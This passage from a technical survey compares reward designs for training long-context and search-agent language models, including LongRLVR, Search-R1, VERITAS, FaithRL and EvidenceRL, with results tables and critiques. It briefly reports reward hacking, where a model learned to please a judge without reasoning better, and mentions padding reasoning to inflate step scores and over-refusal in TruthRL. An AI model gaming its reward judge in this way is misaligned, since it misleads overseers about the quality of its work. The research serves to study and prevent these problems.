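A reward of 1 for each needed passage would encourage the model to list every passage in the document. Chen and colleagues therefore use an F-score, which combines precision P, the share of chosen passages that are needed, with recall R, the share of needed passages that the model chose:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β set to 2, the F-score gives recall more weight than precision. If the model chooses five passages, including three of the four it needs, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F₂ is about 0.71. Listing all 64 passages scores only 0.25. Choosing only two of the needed passages scores 0.56, while choosing all four plus four useless ones scores 0.83, so it is better to choose a few extra passages than to miss needed ones.

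The evidence reward also depends on whether the answer is correct:

r_ctx = ηF₂ + (1 − η) · r_ans · F₂

With the blending factor η at 0.1, the five passages above earn 0.71 if the answer is right and 0.07 if it is wrong. The model receives this on top of the ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer. In a group of four answers, this could give:

| Needed passages chosen | Final answer | Evidence reward | Total | Advantage |
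|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of four, plus two others | Right | 0.71 | 1.71 | +1.44 |
| None | Right | 0 | 1 | +0.43 |
| Three of four, plus two others | Wrong | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.88 |
| None | Wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.98 |

The lucky guess in the second row still has a positive advantage, and most added bonuses do not change that. The third answer found most of the evidence but fares almost as badly as the fourth, which found none.

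The small reward for finding evidence but answering wrongly matters much more when every answer in the group is wrong. GRPO then gives it as much weight as a reward ten times as large, just as it does with a small bonus for support when every answer is correct. A blending factor of 0.1 is therefore enough to teach the model to find evidence for questions it can't yet answer. This fits the experiments, in which 0.1 worked best. Results were worse with a factor of 0, which rewards evidence only when the answer is right, and with a factor of 1, which rewards evidence regardless of the answer.

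### Results on three models

The method requires a record of which passages are needed to answer each question, and hardly any existing datasets provide this for long documents. Chen and colleagues therefore collected books, scientific papers and code of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, divided each document into 64 passages and grouped the passages by subject. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model far larger than the ones they trained, wrote several questions per document, along with the answers and a list of the passages needed. It also graded its own work out of 10. They kept each document's best question only if its grade was at least 9, which left about 46,000 questions.

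The labels are only as accurate as that model's judgement. In the example from the novel, one of the four passages mentions the "frightful climatic changes" and another describes their effects in detail. A model that skipped only the first would probably still have enough evidence to answer, but its F₂ would be 0.79 instead of 1.

They trained three models on these questions, with eight answers per question, and tested them on three benchmarks. RULER-QA is a synthetic test of adjustable length, here up to 128,000 tokens. LongBench v2 has 503 four-option questions about realistic documents, and LongReason has multiple-choice reasoning problems set in long texts.

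| Model | Training | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 62.77 | 30.4 | 49.31 |
| | GRPO, answer only | 67.80 | 32.4 | 49.62 |
| | LongRLVR | 80.33 | 36.2 | 53.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | None | 65.00 | 33.0 | 66.45 |
| | GRPO, answer only | 66.90 | 32.4 | 69.27 |
| | LongRLVR | 78.67 | 38.6 | 79.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | None | 75.20 | 40.2 | 73.55 |
| | GRPO, answer only | 73.17 | 39.8 | 72.33 |
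| | LongRLVR | 88.90 | 46.5 | 78.42 |

Rewarding only the final answer helped little, and the largest model did slightly worse on all three tests than before training. Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions helped just as little. LongRLVR improved all nine scores. Given the number of questions, a two-point change on LongBench v2 could easily be due to chance, but the 13 to 18 points that the models gained on RULER-QA could not.

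On RULER-QA, the advantage over answer-only training was largest at 128,000 tokens, at 16 to 19 points for each model, even though no training document was longer than 64,000 tokens. The theory predicts this, because a model is less likely to find any given passage in a longer text.

Chen and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward alone. With only the answer reward, the model soon stopped getting better at choosing passages, which limited its accuracy. With only the evidence reward, it became very good at choosing passages, but its LongBench v2 score rose quickly and later fell, presumably because it was not rewarded for turning the evidence into a correct answer. The score kept improving only with both rewards.

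The quality of the synthetic questions also mattered. Training on the lowest-graded question for each document instead of the highest-graded one lowered the LongBench v2 score from 38.6 to 34.8. That is still above the 32.4 from answer-only training on the best questions, so the method seems to tolerate some bad labels.

### Does answer-only training have to stall?

A second group, Gao and Marttinen (2026), tested a similar evidence reward in *MAVEN* and found a much smaller benefit. They used 9,000 training questions, a third of them from LongRLVR's data, and rewarded the overlap between the chosen and the needed passages with an ordinary F1 score. Compared with rewarding only the answer, this raised the LongBench v2 score from 32.0 to 33.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 38.8 to 40.1 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 43.5 to 44.6 for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. LongRLVR's gains were between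 3.8 and 6.7 points. The smaller dataset and the different overlap score may both have contributed to the gap, so it is clearer that an evidence reward helps than how much it helps.

In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) challenge the need for an evidence reward. They trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO and rewarded only the final answer, but used a much more varied set of 14,069 questions. Some asked for a fact hidden in unrelated text, some required comparing several documents, and some were mathematics problems with the numbers scattered through a long story. The models' average scores on seven benchmarks rose by 7.2, 3.2 and 6.4 points. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 40.6 to 47.6 on LongBench v2, about as much as any model did with LongRLVR.

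The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter model attempt each question four times and kept only the questions it got right one to three times. This removed most of the questions on which the answer reward fails, which are those where a model finds all the evidence only rarely and by chance. For most of their datasets, they also gave partial credit based on how many words of the reference answer the model produced. Their models had already been trained to reason at length, so they may have been better at finding evidence from the start.

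Chen and colleagues removed easy questions and kept the hard ones. When they removed the hard ones instead, the 7-billion-parameter model's LongBench v2 score fell from 38.6 to 35.8. An evidence reward may therefore help mainly by making hard questions useful for training. The full title of their paper states that long-context reinforcement learning "requires" such rewards, which is too strong, because a developer with enough questions of the right difficulty can evidently do well without them.

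Xu and colleagues also tried rewarding coherent reasoning, as judged by a language model, and the average score in a shorter training run fell from 57.6 to 56.3. This isn't evidence against LongRLVR, because the judge had no list of needed passages to check the reasoning against. Nobody seems to have combined Xu and colleagues' varied questions with labelled evidence, though that would be the most informative comparison.

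### Replacing the labels with a measure of surprise

Labelled evidence is expensive, and developers whose models are already among the strongest have no better model to produce the labels. One alternative is to take the labels from structured data. *LongTraceRL* (2026) does this using Wikipedia-based questions and a reward that checks for particular entities, but this limits the training questions to encyclopedic subjects.

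Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, do without evidence labels. They also object to dividing documents into numbered passages, because a cut can separate information that belongs together. Their model quotes from the document as it reasons, and a second, fixed model measures how surprising each quotation is with and without the document:

r(s) = 1 − L(s | question, document) / L(s)

L is the average negative log probability that the fixed model gives each token, so a higher L means the text is more surprising to the model. For the quotation "The museum opened in 1987", L might be 2.0 without the museum's history and 0.2 with it, giving a reward of 0.9. An invented quotation would stay surprising even with the history, so it would get little or no reward.

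One objection to this reward is that any exact quotation becomes easier to predict when the document is there to copy from, even if the quotation is irrelevant to the question. Yu and colleagues tested this with irrelevant sentences that contained rare names, numbers or other specific facts. These did earn rewards, but the relevant sentence always earned more, by 0.25 to 0.40 on average. A stronger objection is that the reward is an average over the quotations, so a model that quotes one of four needed passages can earn as much as a model that quotes all four. Only the answer reward encourages the model to find the rest, and Chen and colleagues showed that this signal is weak.

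Even so, the method raised Qwen3-8B's LongBench v2 score to 36.2. A model trained with the same instruction to quote, but no reward for the quotations, scored 31.8, so the instruction alone does not explain the gain.

Gao and Marttinen instead have the model keep a list of evidence, to which it can add passages or remove them. They reward it when a change to the list makes the reference answer easier for a fixed model to predict. On LongBench v2, Qwen2.5-14B scored 43.5 with this method and 40.1 with the reward for matching labelled passages. The researchers still used labels to select training questions that needed several passages.

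This approach has a version of the original problem, because a passage that helps only in combination with others gets no credit when the model adds it first. Gao and Marttinen therefore give each passage further credit at the end, according to how much harder the answer would be to predict without it. That helps if the model eventually finds the other passages, but otherwise the first one may still get no credit.

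*InfoMem* (2026), which trains models to keep notes on a long document, also rewards information that makes the correct answer easier to predict, but only when the model's own answer is right. The model therefore learns nothing from groups in which every answer is wrong, as in LongRLVR with a blending factor of 0.

### Training without questions or reference answers

All of these rewards require a reference answer. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid having to supply one. A program removes two to eight paragraphs from a document and shuffles them, and the model must put them back in order. If the correct order is B, A, D, C and the model answers B, A, C, D, it gets 0.5 because two of the four paragraphs are in the right place. It gets 0 if it leaves out a paragraph or uses one twice. The document supplies the correct order,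 so the tasks take only computing time to create.

Two models were trained on 14,000 documents, starting with the puzzles that had the fewest missing paragraphs. The average score on four kinds of RULER task rose from 68.9 to 72.2 for Qwen2.5-7B-1M and from 58.8 to 67.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. With 30,000 documents, the Qwen model gained nearly 10 points.

Much of this improvement was in tasks such as tracking variables and counting words. On RULER's question-answering tasks, averaging the detailed scores gives a rise from 64.5 to 66.6 for Qwen and from 58.3 to 61.2 for Llama, compared with gains of about 14 and 18 points from LongRLVR. Both models' scores rose by about 6 points on one of the two question sets and fell slightly on the other. On LongBench v2, the trained models scored 33.8 and 30.4, compared with the 33.0 and 30.4 that Chen and colleagues had measured for the same models without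 training. Reconstruction seems to teach a model to keep track of a long text, but that is only part of finding the evidence for a particular question.

*OPSDL* (2026) uses no reward. The model writes a question about a short excerpt and is trained to answer it from the whole document as it would from the excerpt alone.

The newest of these methods, *LongZero* (Wan and Chen, 2026), has the model write its own training material. The model first writes a short plan with invented people and organisations, a question, its answer, the facts that support the answer, and some similar but misleading facts. It then expands the plan into eight documents, with the supporting facts spread among them. The question and answer come first because a model that reads long texts badly can't reliably check its own answer to a question written after the documents. Since everything in the documents is fictional,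 the model can't answer from what it learned in earlier training.

The model next attempts its own questions several times, and the program keeps those the model gets right only some of the time. Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave mixed answers to 17.7% of its questions. It got 69.3% right every time and the other 13.0% wrong every time, and many of that last group were faulty. The training set also includes tasks in which the model must reproduce a particular text from a long conversation full of similar ones.

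GRPO on this material raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks from 54.7 to 57.4, and Qwen3-8B's from 44.6 to 45.7. Training on questions that a 397-billion-parameter model wrote about real documents gave averages of 56.0 and 44.8. The differences are small and come from two test runs per model, but they suggest that a developer may not need a stronger model to write the questions. The variety of the questions may matter more, since the same 4-billion-parameter model gained 2.8 points on LongBench v2 with LongZero and 7.0 with the mixed questions that Xu and colleagues assembled.

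LongZero rewards only the final answer on questions about its invented documents. But its plans record which facts support each answer and which document contains each fact, so a program could compute an evidence reward like LongRLVR's without labels from a stronger model. Wan and Chen did not try this. They discarded the questions that the model always got wrong, some of which might have become useful with such a reward if the program could first remove the faulty ones.

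## How can the reasoning steps themselves be rewarded?

LongRLVR's evidence reward scores a list of passages from a document the model already has. A search agent has to find its own evidence, and its queries or reasoning can go wrong even if its final answer is correct. Several groups have therefore tried to reward the steps between the question and the answer.

### Search-R1 and its single reward

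*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that many later search agents follow. Suppose the question is how old the museum's founder was when the museum opened. The model first writes a thought, such as "I need to find out who founded the museum", and then a search query between two tags. When the closing tag appears, a program pauses the model, runs the search and adds the top three passages to the text. These show that Anna Holm founded the museum in 1987, so the model searches for her date of birth, finds 1931 and answers 56. Researchers call the whole record of thoughts, queries, passages and answer a trajectory. It ends when the model answers or runs out of permitted actions.

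Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA by searching Wikipedia, and rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer. The best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 on exact match across seven question sets, compared with 0.304 for a model of the same size that received passages from a single search. The researchers left the retrieved passages out of the training calculation. When they included them, the score fell to 0.343.

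The 0.431 came from PPO, the older algorithm with a separate value model. GRPO learned faster but sometimes collapsed after many steps, and reached only 0.350 from the same starting model. In the other three comparisons, with a smaller model or an instruction-tuned one, GRPO scored about one point higher than PPO. Jin and colleagues recommend PPO because it was more stable, but neither algorithm gave clearly better final results.

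GRPO has a further weakness in this setting, which *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) calls credit conflation. A search agent needs to find evidence and then use it, but every token it writes gets the same advantage. Suppose that n₁ of the G attempts at a question find a passage with the answer and n₀ do not. If the two sets of attempts succeed at rates p₁ and p₀, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the advantages of the attempts that found the passage add up to

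n₁n₀(p₁ − p₀) / (Gσ)

Suppose four of eight attempts find Holm's date of birth. If three of those four answer 56 and only one of the other four guesses it, the advantages of the four that found the date sum to +2, and training favours finding the passage. But if the model can often answer from memory, so that three out of four succeed either way, the sum is 0, and training gives no net encouragement to the searches that found the evidence. An attempt that finds the date but gets the subtraction wrong even receives a negative advantage.

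### The links between thoughts, passages and answers

The three checks that Zhou and colleagues propose show where Search-R1's reasoning is weakest. These are its scores with 7 billion parameters:

| Link | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| The query follows from the thought before it | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| The next thought uses the retrieved passages | 0.685 | 0.564 |
| The final answer appears in the last thought | 0.808 | 0.774 |

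Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two links, and a simple text match tested the last one. The model's searches usually matched the need it had just stated, but on HotpotQA it used what it had just read only 56% of the time.

In one trajectory, the model was asked what title Louisa Goldman's husband held. The search returned a passage naming Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of the banker Walter Sachs. The model wrote that there was no information about her husband, repeated the query and answered "partner", which was Walter's position at Goldman Sachs.

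The score for using passages may be too generous. Zhou and colleagues define good use as a valid summary, synthesis or deduction, but they tell the judge to check only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information. Reasoning that discusses a passage but gets its meaning wrong could pass.

### Rewarding the use of retrieved passages

VERITAS, the training method of Zhou and colleagues, adds these checks to Search-R1's reward. It uses PPO, not GRPO, so its results show what such a reward can do but not how well it would work with group comparisons. The full reward is

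R = R_correct + 0.05 R_use + 0.02 R_answer

R_correct is the exact-match reward, R_use rewards thoughts that use the retrieved passages, and R_answer rewards a final answer that appears in the last thought. The researchers did not reward queries for following from thoughts, because the existing models already did this well. They kept both weights small because performance fell when either was above 0.05.

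Asking Claude to judge every thought during training would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples from Search-R1's trajectories and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reproduce the labels. This form of distillation trains the judge, not the search agent. The smaller judge agreed with Claude on 90% of held-out examples and with one of the researchers on 91 out of 100.

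The timing of the reward also mattered. For the first pass through the training questions, the model was rewarded only for correct answers. The other rewards then rose steadily to full strength over the next half pass. These are the averages over the seven question sets:

| Training | Exact match | Passages used | Answer in last thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Delayed reward for using passages | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
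| Delayed rewards for both links | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |
| Reward for using passages from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 | not reported |

Rewarding the use of passages also made answers more consistent with the last thought, by as much as rewarding that consistency directly. The direct reward therefore seems unnecessary.

The gain in exact match is small but probably real. Three further runs with different random seeds scored 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445, all above Search-R1. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning leads to more accurate answers, but the results on individual datasets don't support this well. On Natural Questions, the use of passages rose from 0.762 to 0.933, while exact match rose only from 0.482 to 0.486. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match rose by 0.042, the largest gain on any dataset, while the use of passages barely rose, from 0.349 to 0.354. That dataset and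 Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, account for about two thirds of the average gain in accuracy. The extra reward may have helped in some other way, for instance by changing how the model explored during training.

Without the delay, the model used passages more often but answered fewer questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to score higher with the judge without reasoning better. They may be right, since the distilled judge supplied both the training reward and the scores in the table. However, this model was as accurate as Search-R1. If it was really using the passages, a lawyer who wants to check the reasoning might reasonably prefer it.

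The weights might need to change for GRPO because it can give even a bonus of 0.05 a large influence when every answer in a group is correct.

### FaithRL's reward for answers and refusals

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO and checks each sentence of the reasoning. The models answer from supplied documents and don't search. The method combines a reward for the final response with a rule that adjusts how strongly training reinforces each step.

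They trained on MuSiQue questions, some of which could not be answered from the documents. To test the models on other data, they made unanswerable versions of questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, usually by removing one of the documents needed. If the question is how old Holm was when the museum opened, removing her biography makes "I don't know" the correct response. They never removed the document for the first step, because the question often mentions the fact in that document. They also discarded a question if Qwen2.5-7B still reached the original answer in any of 32 attempts.

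The rewards depend on how the model performed before training. If it gave a correct response with probability x₀ and a wrong answer with probability y₀, the rewards are:

- y₀ for a correct response, including a refusal when the documents lack the answer
- 0 for refusing a question that the documents can answer
- −x₀ for a wrong answer.

By the general rule for when guessing pays, attempting a question that the documents can answer is better than refusing when the model's chance of being right is above

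x₀ / (x₀ + y₀)

Before training, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 62.3% correct responses and 30.4% wrong ones on the three tests, which would give a threshold of about 67%. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 67.8% correct and 16.2% wrong, which would give a threshold of 81%. TruthRL's neutral reward for refusals sets the threshold at 50% for every model.

If we ignore mistaken refusals, the threshold is the share of the model's earlier responses that were correct, so an attempt is worthwhile only if the model is more likely to be right than it was on average. A risk that a document is missing raises the threshold, because a justified refusal earns y₀. If Llama estimates a 10% chance that the answer is missing, it should attempt the question only if it would be right at least 78% of the time when the answer is present.

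Gui and colleagues present this as a way to avoid arbitrary settings, but it would deter guessing least in the models that make the most mistakes. A model that starts with 20% correct and 70% wrong responses, for example, would have a threshold of only 22%. That might help it learn to answer at all, but it would be a strange policy for a medical or legal system, where mistakes can do serious harm.

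### Which steps to reinforce

A verifier, Llama 3.3 70B, checks each sentence of the reasoning against a list of the facts needed to answer the question. The step rule then multiplies the sentence's share of the update by 1 or by a smaller number α. Gui and colleagues got the best results with α = 0, which gives:

| | Step supported by the needed facts | Unsupported step |
|---|---|---|
| Response with a positive advantage | Fully reinforced | No update |
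| Response with a negative advantage | No update | Fully discouraged |

Suppose one response correctly states that the museum opened in 1987 and that Holm was born in 1931, but subtracts wrongly and answers 46. Training under this rule does not discourage the two correct sentences, whereas ordinary GRPO would make them less likely. In another response, the model guesses that museum founders are usually 56, which happens to give the right answer. Training does not reinforce that guess, but it may still reinforce the answer "56" that follows, because the rule covers only the reasoning steps.

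"Supported" has a narrower meaning here than in other work on grounding. The verifier compares each sentence only with the needed facts, not with all the supplied sources. "Adult tickets cost six euros" counts as unsupported even if the price list confirms it, because the price is irrelevant to Holm's age. The verifier also rejects sentences that only state a plan or repeat something already said.

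A simpler approach is to combine the step judgements into one reward for the whole response. The step-level benchmark *GRACE* rewards the share of steps that a small trained model judges faithful. But good and bad sentences in the same response then get the same advantage, and the model could raise its score by padding the reasoning with easy, well-supported sentences. FaithRL gives no extra reward for a higher share of supported steps, so the model gains less from padding.

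FaithRL's rule has no effect when all the responses in a group get the same reward, because it only multiplies the advantages, which are all zero in that case. LongRLVR avoids this by adding its evidence reward before computing the advantages.

### FaithRL's results

These are the percentages of correct and wrong responses, averaged over the three tests:

| Model | Training | Correct overall | Wrong overall | Correct when answerable | Refused when unanswerable |
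|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 62.3 | 30.4 | 56.2 | 68.4 |
| | GRPO | 80.7 | 16.1 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| | TruthRL | 81.2 | 13.1 | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| | FaithRL | 84.3 | 9.8 | 77.0 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 67.8 | 16.2 | 49.3 | 86.3 |
| | GRPO | 82.8 | 14.4 | 78.2 | 87.5 |
| | TruthRL | 82.2 | 9.3 | 73.3 | 91.1 |
| | FaithRL | 82.4 | 7.3 | 70.7 | 94.1 |

FaithRL gave the fewest wrong answers overall for both models, but its advantage in correct responses comes entirely from refusing more of the unanswerable questions. It got fewer of the answerable questions right than GRPO did, by about 3 points for Llama and nearly 8 for Qwen. With Llama, TruthRL did slightly better than FaithRL on the answerable questions, with more correct answers and fewer wrong ones (9.7% compared with 11.3%).

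The overall scores therefore depend on the mix of questions, and these averages weight answerable and unanswerable ones equally. Based on the figures in the table, FaithRL gives more correct responses than GRPO only if the share of unanswerable questions is above about 23% with Llama or 53% with Qwen. A company whose manuals cover nearly everything its customers ask might get more correct answers from plain GRPO, though it would also get more wrong ones.

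Gui and colleagues prefer a combined measure, the truthful helpfulness score. Llama scored 64.2 on it when trained with FaithRL and 54.4 with TruthRL. They prove that maximising FaithRL's reward is equivalent to maximising this score. The score is therefore a fair test of whether the training achieved its aim, but not a neutral way to compare FaithRL with methods that have other aims.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One question asks where Henri Christophe and other slaves staged the uprising that led to a new state. The researchers had removed the document with the expected answer, Saint-Domingue, the colony's name at the time. The GRPO model answered "Haiti" and was marked wrong. The FaithRL model wrote that the uprising clearly took place in Haiti, but refused to answer because the documents didn't give a more exact location. Most readers would find the GRPO model's answer more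 useful.

### Did the reasoning improve?

During training, the share of Qwen's reasoning steps that the verifier judged supported rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. It hardly changed under GRPO or TruthRL. This is the clearest evidence that rewarding only final answers and refusals doesn't improve the steps.

Part of the rise may reflect a change in style. In two examples from Gui and colleagues, the FaithRL model reasoned in about three steps and the GRPO model in about six. Because the verifier rejects plans, dropping a sentence such as "Next, I need to find her date of birth" would raise the share of supported steps without making the remaining reasoning more accurate.

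FaithRL also did better than GRPO in mathematics, which the models had not practised in this training. On GSM8K, the published solutions supported 74.1% of the reasoning steps for FaithRL and 67.5% for GRPO. FaithRL solved 86.9% of the problems, compared with 72.3% for GRPO. Gui and colleagues don't give the model's score before training, so FaithRL may have harmed the model's mathematics less than GRPO did, rather than improved it.

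They also tested the two parts of the method separately on Qwen:

| Training | Correct overall | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| With FaithRL's reward only | 79.8 | 8.8 |
| With the step rule only | 77.8 | 12.0 |
| With both | 82.4 | 7.3 |

The new reward for the final response accounts for most of the reduction in wrong answers. The step rule alone did little and made the model less accurate, but adding it to the new reward recovered most of the lost correct responses. This may be because harsher penalties for wrong answers also discourage good reasoning that ends in a mistake, and the step rule protects that reasoning.

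Checking the steps added only 13.7% to the GPU time of training with GRPO, partly because the verifier could reuse its processing of the documents from one step to the next. Both methods used the 70-billion-parameter model to judge final answers, so a developer switching from exact-match scoring would see a larger increase.

The list of needed facts is harder to obtain. MuSiQue breaks each question into simpler ones with answers, and a language model turned these question-answer pairs into statements. For a question about when the writer of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died, the statements are that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991. Few collections of real documents come with similar breakdowns.

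### Does the right evidence guarantee the right answer?

Gui and colleagues argue that a model trained to use exactly the right evidence will become both accurate and honest. Their argument assumes that a response that uses all the needed facts will reach the correct answer, and that a response that uses nothing else will not contain a wrong answer.

They tested both assumptions on 39,876 MuSiQue questions, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Before training, Qwen used all the needed facts in 10,288 responses and gave the correct answer in 72.9% of them. In the other 27.1%, the model made a mistake after finding everything it needed. After FaithRL training, 91.2% of the responses that used all the needed facts were correct. The second assumption held more often, in 89.5% of the relevant responses before training and 96.1% after.

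The researchers average the results from before and after training and conclude that the assumptions hold more than 80% of the time. This average isn't very meaningful, because FaithRL rewards correct answers and so trains the model to make the first assumption true. The 72.9% figure better describes the model whose training the theory is supposed to justify, and it is a good reason to keep a reward for the final answer.

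In this check, the number of responses that the judge considered strictly faithful fell from 14,355 to 10,208 after training, even though the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. The two measurements may define support differently, as the judge compares the reasoning with all the supplied documents. Even so, the fall suggests that the rise depends partly on how the verifier counts supported steps.

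The theory also assumes that each question has only one set of needed facts. This is reasonable for MuSiQue, whose designers built each question from a particular chain, but ordinary documents may contain more than one such set. For example, a plaque might give the founder's age at the opening. A model that read the plaque would be right and fully grounded, but the verifier might mark its reasoning as unsupported because the list of needed facts contains only the two dates.

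### Crediting the search that found the evidence

The training program does not need a list of required facts if it can measure how much each retrieved document helps. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more likely the reference answer becomes with each document, and uses this to credit individual searches. LongR and MAVEN apply similar measures to long documents instead.

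After each search, the program gives a frozen copy of the current model the question and all the documents found so far. It then measures how likely the copy is to write the reference answer:

Φ(D) = (1/L) Σ log π(y_l | question, D, y_1, …, y_{l−1})

D is the set of documents, y_l is token l of the reference answer, and L is the answer's length. The program leaves out the agent's thoughts and queries because the agent could otherwise raise the score by mentioning a likely answer in its reasoning, even if the search had found nothing.

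The agent can search up to three times. The credit for search k depends on the change in Φ from just before that search to the end:

U_k = (Φ(D_3) − Φ(D_{k−1})) / 6

Suppose Φ is −8 without any documents, rises to −4 after the first search, falls to −7 when the second returns misleading passages, and stays there after the third. The credits are 1/6, −1/2 and 0. The first search gets only a little credit because the second undid most of its benefit. But a search that finds only the founder's name can also get credit if it leads to a later search for her date of birth. A search that returns only documents the agent already has can't get positive credit, so the agent gains nothing by repeating a query before a useful one.

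The program then compares each credit with those from other attempts at the same question, limits the result to between −2 and 2, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to the ordinary advantage for the query and the thought before it. The advantage for the final answer does not change.

This lets the model learn from groups in which every answer is wrong. During training of the 3-billion-parameter model, 3,285 of the 8,192 groups (40%) contained no correct answer, and the new credit provided a signal in 97.8% of them.

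### How much the extra credit helps

On the same seven question sets that Jin and colleagues used, these were the average exact-match scores:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.75 | 29.93 |
| GRPO | 37.19 | 37.82 |
| RLOO | 35.43 | 40.56 |
| Evidence-based credit | 38.22 | 42.62 |

The new method beat GRPO by 1.03 points with the smaller model and 4.80 with the larger one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a stronger model benefits more because it is better at judging which documents help. Another possible explanation is that the GRPO baseline was weak. With GRPO, the larger model scored less than a point above the smaller one, and below the 39.6 that Jin and colleagues reported for GRPO with the same model. RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, did much better. The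 new method beat RLOO by only 2.06 points with the larger model.

The experiments that changed one part at a time give stronger support for the method. In one, the researchers trained the smaller model with a slightly different version of the method. When they gave credit only to the query and not to the thought before it, the score fell from 38.05 to 35.27, below plain GRPO, even though there was still a signal in 98% of the groups with no correct answer. The signal therefore also has to reach the reasoning that led to the search.

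If only one attempt in eight finds a useful document, GRPO's usual rescaling hides whether the document helped slightly or a great deal. Wang and colleagues avoided this by splitting the group in half, comparing each attempt with the other half, and setting a minimum standard deviation. Returning to the usual comparison lowered the score from 38.05 to 36.01.

In one example, the question was where the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV is located. The GRPO model found the country's name, Cabo Verde, but then ran the same query two more times and gave the name as its answer. The model with evidence-based credit searched for Cabo Verde's location and correctly answered that it was in the central Atlantic Ocean. Across all the questions, the smaller model repeated a query in 42.4% of trajectories after GRPO and 24.8% with evidence-based credit. Fewer repeated queries can't explain the larger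 model's improvement, because it repeated queries in 0.7% of trajectories after GRPO and 8.4% with evidence-based credit.

As with MAVEN, a document that helps only in combination with others may get no credit. If the agent finds the founder's name but never her date of birth, the name may not make "56" any more likely. *Grounded Credit Assignment* simply checks whether the retrieved text contains the reference answer, so it would miss such a passage too. *EG-GRPO* (2026) avoids the problem by starting from a list of required claims. A judge model credits each claim to the earliest search that found support for it, so the founder's name counts even without her date of birth. Like FaithRL, this method needs a list of what the answer depends on.

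*Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) applies the same principle to an agent that keeps notes on a long document. The method gives separate rewards for adding, dropping and linking evidence, and compares each action only with others of the same kind in the group. A good decision to drop a misleading passage is therefore not compared with a correct final answer.

Wang and colleagues' main results all measure exact match, which doesn't show whether the agent used the documents it found or answered from memory. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) examined this question for several forms of retrieval credit. The credit helped agents find more of the evidence they needed, but agents that had found similar amounts answered about equally well with or without it. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from better searching. VERITAS and FaithRL instead try to improve how the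 model uses the evidence it finds.

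## Do the gains carry over to medicine, law and images?

Most of the experiments so far concern encyclopaedic questions with short answers, such as "1987", that a program can check. Answers in medicine, law and imaging are harder to check this way. A patient may have several diagnoses, each with more than one name, and a physical examination may point to one while a scan points to another. A tax law may or may not cover an agreement, depending on how a lawyer classifies it. An image contains no sentences for an entailment checker to compare with the answer. Researchers have nevertheless used GRPO in all three areas, and by their measures the models' reasoning became better supported. Accuracy improved less consistently, and in one legal experiment the number of wrong answers with apparently good support tripled.

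### Diagnosing heart patients

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, trained models to read an intensive-care patient's hospital record and write five ranked heart diagnoses, with a paragraph of reasoning for each. The record includes the patient's complaint and history, the physical examination and any scans. The researchers removed the sections in which doctors had summarised their conclusions, and used the hospital's diagnosis codes as reference answers. The reward is

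R = R_format + R_correct + 2 · (g + 1)/2

R_format is 1 when the output follows the required layout, and R_correct is the share of the first three diagnoses that match a reference answer. The last part of the reward uses g, a score from −1 to 1 for how well the record supports the reasoning.

Exact match would reject many correct diagnoses, because the same condition can have many names. A small medical language model therefore turns each name into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program accepts two names as a match if their lists are similar enough. A language-model judge agreed with 98.0% of the matches this strict rule accepted, but the rule found only 58.0% of the matches the judge recognised. In TruthRL, missed matches had led the model to refuse almost every question, but here a refusal loses the format reward, which requires five diagnoses.

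To compute g, an entailment checker estimates the probability that the record supports the reasoning and subtracts the probability that the record contradicts it. A full record is too long for the checker, so the program combines the complaint and history with one other section at a time and uses the score furthest from zero as g. This method handles conflicting evidence badly. If the examination scores 0.9 and a scan scores −0.85, g is 0.9 and the model gets no penalty for ignoring the scan.

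The weight of 2 makes support count for more than correctness. A response with three wrong diagnoses and fully supported reasoning receives the same reward as one with three correct diagnoses and reasoning that the record neither supports nor contradicts.

Tamo and colleagues trained their model on data from 3,700 patients and tested it on another 1,000. In the table, diagnosis F1 compares the model's first three diagnoses with the recorded ones. Grounding is the average of g over the sections of the record, multiplied by 100.

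| Model | Measure | No training | Reward for format and correctness | With the grounding reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Diagnosis F1 | 37.0 | 57.5 | 54.5 |
| | Grounding | 45.3 | 56.4 | 77.0 |
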